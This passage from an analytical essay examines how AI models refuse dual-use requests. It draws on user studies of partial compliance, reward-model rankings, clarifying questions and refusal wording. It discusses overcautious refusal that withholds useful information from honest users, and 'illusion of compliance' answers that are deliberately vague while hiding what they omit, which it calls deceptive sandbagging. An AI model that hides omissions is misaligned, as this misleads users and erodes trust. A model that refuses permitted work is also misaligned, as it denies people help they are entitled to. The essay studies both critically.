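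A trial on the pornography site Pornhub tested such messages on people closer to their intended audience. Pornhub and British child-protection organisations showed a warning and a chatbot to anyone in the UK who searched for terms related to child abuse material. The chatbot directed people to support services. These searches fell significantly during the trial, and more people sought help.

Every such search triggered the warning, so there was no randomly chosen group that searched without seeing it, and other changes over the same period could explain some of the fall. The warning and the chatbot also appeared together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed.

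Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) describes one of the largest real-world studies of search warnings, which also direct people to anonymous support. Protect Children concludes that such messages can interrupt and prevent abuse on a large scale, though preventing a search is easier to measure than preventing abuse.

### Why "for educational purposes only" is different

A person considering something illegal can be expected to go ahead when:

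B > p × F + c

Here *B* is what he hopes to gain, *p* is his estimate of the chance of being caught, *F* is the penalty he expects and *c* is the effort of getting past any obstacle. A reminder that the police can trace visitors may raise *p*, and a statement that the material is illegal may raise *F*. Blocking the search as well raises *c*. An offer of confidential help instead gives someone who is unsure about going ahead something else to do at that moment.

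The line "for educational purposes only" above a set of harmful instructions mentions no penalty, blocks nothing and offers no help, and it may even give the reader an excuse. The warning on the decoy site, by contrast, appeared before visitors got what they had come for, so they still had to decide whether to continue.

The experiments do not show which of these features matters most. The written warning on Swap My Babe, for example, stated the law and pointed visitors to Australia's online safety regulator for more information. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (2024) explains that charities such as Stop It Now! UK also do both, discouraging people from viewing illegal material and encouraging them to consider anonymous treatment.

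None of these studies tested deterrence messages in a general AI assistant. OpenAI's shoplifting example has a similar form, with a refusal, a legal warning and an alternative. But an assistant's user can reword a refused request in seconds, and someone planning fraud may be more committed than someone who clicks on an advertisement for a pornography site. The messages would also have to be true. An assistant that falsely told users the police were watching might deter some of them, but it would mislead the rest.

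A developer could test whether warnings and offers of help deter users by randomly adding a legal warning, an offer of help, both or neither to its model's refusals, then counting how many users try again. If 30% normally try again, the test would need about 3,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 27%. A large developer could easily find that many. Some people who stopped trying might have moved to another company's model, so the developer would also need to survey a sample of them or work with other companies to find out.

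## What partial help gives users, and whether it must be declared

Many of the people a model refuses mean no harm, and they usually prefer partial help to a refusal. But in the main experiment on this, the partial answers did not indicate what was left out, so there is also the question of whether a model may withhold information without saying so.

### What people thought of five responses

Zheng, Hu and colleagues ran that experiment in 2025 with 480 people in the United States, who made 3,840 judgements. Each participant used four chatbots, which covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. They saw two questions for each chatbot and imagined a harmless motive for one and a harmful motive for the other. For example, someone who asks how to light a fire without matches could be preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence.

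The chatbot answered one of the two questions in full. It responded to the other with partial compliance, a refusal with alternatives, a refusal with reasons or a hard refusal. Some participants got full answers when their motives were harmless, and others when their motives were harmful. GPT-4o had written every answer in advance. Participants rated each response on seven-point scales, and the table shows how much the average ratings differed from those for a full answer.

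| Response | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |
| Refusal with alternatives | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Refusal with reasons | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Hard refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |

Compared with hard refusal, partial compliance more than halved the negative effect on each of the seven ratings in the analysis, including how ethical the response seemed and whether people would use the chatbot again. Giving reasons for a refusal made it seem much more transparent but only a little less frustrating.

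Participants' motives explained about 2% of the variation in how helpful they found a response, and almost none in the other ratings. The match between the response and their expectations explained far more. But participants rated that match in the same survey, so it may be little more than another measure of satisfaction.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues also report that people with harmful motives reacted worse to refusals than people with harmless ones. Their published coefficients do not support this for satisfaction. The regression includes a term for whether the response suited the motive, but this term is fully determined by the response and the motive, so the separate coefficients have no clear meaning. The sums of the coefficients can be interpreted. They give the following differences in satisfaction, compared with a full answer to someone with a harmless motive.

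| Response | Harmless motive | Harmful motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0 | −0.33 |
| Partial compliance | −1.56 | −1.58 |
| Refusal with alternatives | −3.01 | −2.80 |
| Refusal with reasons | −3.16 | −2.54 |
| Hard refusal | −3.94 | −3.28 |

People with harmless motives were less satisfied with every kind of refusal than people with harmful motives, perhaps because they felt wrongly accused. Both groups were equally satisfied with partial compliance, but liked full answers best. In the same analysis, participants thought fully answering someone with a harmful motive was more ethical than restricting or refusing the answer.

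### Why a satisfied user is not evidence of safety

Satisfaction ratings help to estimate what honest people lose when a model restricts its answers, but not how much harm the restriction prevents. A burglar would be happier with working instructions than with generalities, so if satisfaction measured safety, the safest policy would be to answer everything. OpenAI's reviewers also preferred safe completion, but they rated safety separately.

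The questions were also very mild, including "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?" A full answer to either is harmless whatever the motive, and the researchers had checked that no response contained harmful content. This may be why participants saw little wrong with helping someone who had a bad motive. They might react differently to a full answer about how to make a poisonous gas.

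Nobody in the experiment needed the answers either. A tenant who was really locked out might like a vague reply less after finding that it didn't help them get back in. The researchers could not confirm that participants stayed in their assigned roles, and participants could not ask for more after the chatbot's single reply. Participants also saw a full answer from the same chatbot just before or after the restricted one, which may have made the restricted one look worse than it would have alone.

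### What models did, and what reward models preferred

Zheng, Hu and colleagues then tested nine models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the full set of 45 mild questions from which they had drawn the experiment's questions. They also used 440 questions from another test set, which sound harmful but are harmless in context. They asked each model every question with no motive, with a harmless motive and with a harmful one. The models used partial compliance less often than the other kinds of refusal, and least often when the motive was harmful.

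These models are from 2024 and 2025. More than a fifth of answers to the dual-use prompts that Uppaal and colleagues used in 2026 were general, so partial compliance may have become more common, but the two sets of prompts differ too much for us to be sure.

Training may explain why the older models used partial compliance so rarely. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a separate model that scores answers so that training can favour the better ones. The researchers tested five reward models and also used GPT-4o as a judge. These often ranked partial compliance below every other kind of refusal, while several ranked hard refusals first when the user's motive was harmful. Their rankings also differed. On the harmful-sounding questions, two reward models ranked full answers first even when the user had a harmful motive.

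Zheng, Hu and colleagues conclude that reward models undervalue the restricted response that users like best. But a low score for a deliberately vague answer is not clearly a mistake, because users get little help and aren't told what was left out. A better test would use a partial answer that is specific about what it covers and states what it leaves out.

### Answers that hide what they leave out

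In the experiment, partial compliance meant a response that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete". GPT-4o was instructed not to say that it was refusing part of the request or limiting its answer. Zheng, Hu and colleagues compare this to the evasions people use to be polite, and call the result an "illusion of compliance".

A partial answer may or may not disclose that something has been left out. A chatbot could tell the tenant who asked about locks that "locks can fail in various ways, depending on their design". Or it could name the main methods and add that it has left out the tools and steps, which a locksmith could explain. Both replies withhold the instructions, but the tenant learns only from the second that there is more to know and where to find it.

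Hiding an omission can be dangerous. A carer who asks how much of a medicine would be harmful may take a vague reply to mean there is no clear limit. If the reply had included a notice that the figure was being withheld, she would have known to call a pharmacist.

Users cannot be relied on to notice when a partial answer conceals its limits. In the experiment, participants rated partial compliance about as transparent as a refusal with reasons, although only the refusal stated its limits. They did see that something was missing, rating partial answers 1.34 points lower than full ones for how far the chatbot had complied, compared with a drop of 4.18 points for hard refusals.

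None of the five responses gave partial information and also said that something was missing. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the preference for partial compliance came from the information and how much from the concealment. If it was mostly the information, developers could have their models declare omissions without losing much of users' goodwill. A study could settle this by showing people the same partial answer with and without a sentence about what it leaves out.

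### What developers' rules say

Claude's constitution rules out undeclared partial help, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. When Claude helps with all or part of a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short, rather than "deceptively sandbagging", which means giving a worse answer on purpose while implying that it is the best Claude can do. Claude doesn't have to explain why it is declining, but it must say that it is. Mowshowitz thinks this is a good rule for people too.

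OpenAI's rules also favour openness, though in more general terms. When OpenAI replaced its older style of refusal with safe completion in its September 2025 Model Spec, it expected responses around safety boundaries to become more transparent as well as more helpful. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) announced the latest revision, which makes honesty and transparency one of five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

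A deliberately vague answer that looks complete is hard to reconcile with that value, because it misleads the user about what the model is doing. The revision also drops much of the Spec's detailed guidance on style, leaving more to the model's judgement. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

### Whether openness helps attackers

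The main argument for declaring an omission is that honest users can then look elsewhere. The main argument against it is that if a model says it has left out a step, an attacker learns that the model probably has the step and that rewording the question may be worthwhile. In about a quarter of cases in the tests by Uppaal and colleagues, some wordings of a dual-use prompt got a safe answer and others got an unsafe one.

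A precise statement of what was left out can reveal even more. A chemist who reads "I have left out the temperature" learns that the temperature matters. An attacker who gets a vague answer with no such statement might assume the model has no more information and give up.

Hiding the fact that an answer is incomplete probably works best on beginners, since experts are more likely to notice the gap, but even a beginner can compare the answer with another model's. It also misleads every honest beginner who asks the same question, and they probably far outnumber those who mean harm. If users learn that a model sometimes hides what it knows, they also have reason to doubt its complete answers.

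A model can reduce the risk by saying that it has left something out, without identifying what or explaining why. If it says "I've kept this general and left out practical details", a trainee locksmith knows to consult a textbook, while a burglar learns little that he could not infer from the answer. Anthropic's rule allows this, and it seems the best default for ordinary dual-use questions. For the most dangerous subjects, the better response is usually a refusal, which already makes it clear that the model is withholding help.

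### Asking what the user needs

A model can ask what someone wants instead of guessing. *FalseReject* (2025) describes training answers that respond to ambiguous requests by explaining the concern and encouraging users to clarify their intent or consult a professional. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes instructions to ask one question when missing context could change the safe response, and otherwise to answer or refuse straight away. Its general finding is that such instructions change how readily a model refuses more than how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

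*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest relevant test and shows what happens when models learn the user's purpose, though it did not have them ask anything. The researchers took 398 requests that sound harmful and gave each a harmless purpose. For example, one user asks how to impersonate a celebrity on social media and turns out to be taking a marketing course. A language model played the users in 5,970 conversations with 14 models.

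To measure usefulness, the researchers made a checklist for each request, with an average of 18 pieces of harmless information that would serve the user's real purpose. They counted how many of these a model supplied over the whole conversation. They also scored each reply for harm from 1 to 5 and counted a conversation as harmful if any reply scored 4 or more.

| Model | Useful information: first reply | Useful information: purpose stated at the start | Useful information: purpose explained later | Harmful: first reply | Harmful: purpose explained later |
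|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 49.9% | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 65.4% | 4.3% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 52.1% | 57.4% | 18.1% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 75.2% | 9.4% | 65.0% |

All 14 models became more useful once they knew the purpose of the request, so misreading it had led them to withhold much of the information. All 14 were also harmful more often, by about 4 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and more than 55 for Qwen3-Next-80B.

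Longer conversations explain part of both changes, since each extra reply is another chance to add something useful or make a mistake. GPT-5.4's average harm score, based on the worst reply in each conversation, rose from 1.4 to 2.1 even when users never explained themselves, and to 2.7 when they did. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues suggest that explaining a purpose over several turns works better than stating it at the start. But the longer conversations also gave models several replies in which to cover the checklist, rather than the one they had with a single prompt.

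Stating the purpose at the start is also the condition most like a model asking about the purpose before it answers. It gave most of the benefit at much less risk. GPT-5.4 gave twice as much useful information as in its first reply without the purpose, while its harm score rose only from 1.4 to 1.6. This favours asking one early question over a long negotiation.

An initial hard refusal gave no lasting protection. Whether a conversation began with a refusal or substantial help, its average harm score ended between 3.0 and 3.3 once the user had explained the purpose. The user's next message mattered more than the model's first response. Explaining why they wanted the information made the next reply 16.4 percentage points more useful than average. Reframing the request around the harmless purpose made it 14.9 points more useful, but raised harm more than twice as much as explaining did. Arguing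 with the refusal or only rewording the request made replies less useful without making them safer.

Users can lie about their purpose, and the model usually has no way to check. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 users mean harm, that eight of those 10 invent a harmless purpose, and that the other 990 users truthfully state one. The share of harmful users among those who state a harmless purpose is then 0.8%, compared with 1% among all users. A clarifying question therefore does little to identify harmful users, and a model that gives full instructions to anyone who states a plausible harmless purpose is barely safer than one that never asks.

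Asking about the user's purpose is more useful for choosing what to put in the answer. A locked-out tenant needs a locksmith, while a novelist needs enough detail to make a scene believable. A burglar who claims to be a novelist gets help with a scene, which is of little use for breaking into a house. The method is safe when the answer for each purpose would also be safe to give to someone who lied about having that purpose.

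Scale Labs, the research group of the data company Scale AI, studied refusals to people who defend computer systems, and reports that models refused more often when these users said they were authorised. It recommends that authorisation come through the system itself and not just as a claim in the prompt, much like the verified access that OpenAI and Anthropic now offer.

### How refusals are worded

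When a model declines, its wording can suggest that the user has done something wrong. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classified the 3,200 responses. The models declined in 77% of cases. Of these refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason such as harm or illegality, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's rules and 1% cited a lack of ability.

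Models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%. Across the 16 models, 39% of refusals included some substantive alternative help, and 55% offered help with something else.

Li and colleagues argue that giving ethical reasons puts the blame on the user, whereas citing the model's rules puts it on the company. But an ethical reason need not blame anyone, as in "This could injure someone". The study's prompts were also clearly harmful, so disapproval was often fair, and the figures may not apply to dual-use questions. For those, a model could respond "I keep this general because I can't tell who is asking", which is honest about both the limit and the reason.

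Disapproval is most worrying when users are distressed. Refusals about suicide and self-harm were the most sympathetic in the study, but about 40% still presented the request or intention as wrong. Li and colleagues point out that people who think about harming themselves may already feel ashamed, and that clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude.

Li and colleagues also criticise some expressions of concern. When a user asked where to find child abuse material, Claude Opus 4.6 refused and gave the number of a confidential helpline for people attracted to children. The researchers think such replies treat the user as mentally ill and could provoke an argument. But charities make similar offers of help in their deterrence campaigns, and searches for such material fell when Pornhub displayed these offers. Li and colleagues analysed only what the models wrote, so they could not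 tell whether users felt insulted or sought help.

*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that users either escalate or stop when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word. It recommends that the chatbot acknowledge the person's point of view and suggest a next step, which it can do without giving way on the content.

### Where refused users go next

Scale Labs writes that security defenders "quietly work around the tools that were supposed to help them", and Alibaba expects worried parents to turn to worse sources. Both claims are plausible, but none of these studies seems to have followed refused users beyond the conversation.

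Where users go after a refusal affects both how much it harms them and how much misuse it prevents. If the tenant finds a good answer on a search engine within a minute, the refusal did her little harm, but a burglar could find the same answer just as quickly. If she ends up on a forum with bad advice and breaks her lock, an openly partial answer would have served her better. A study could recruit volunteers who agree to share their searches and chatbot use, and randomly vary how a chatbot restricts its answers to harmless test questions. It could then record which sources people try next and whether they find correct information.
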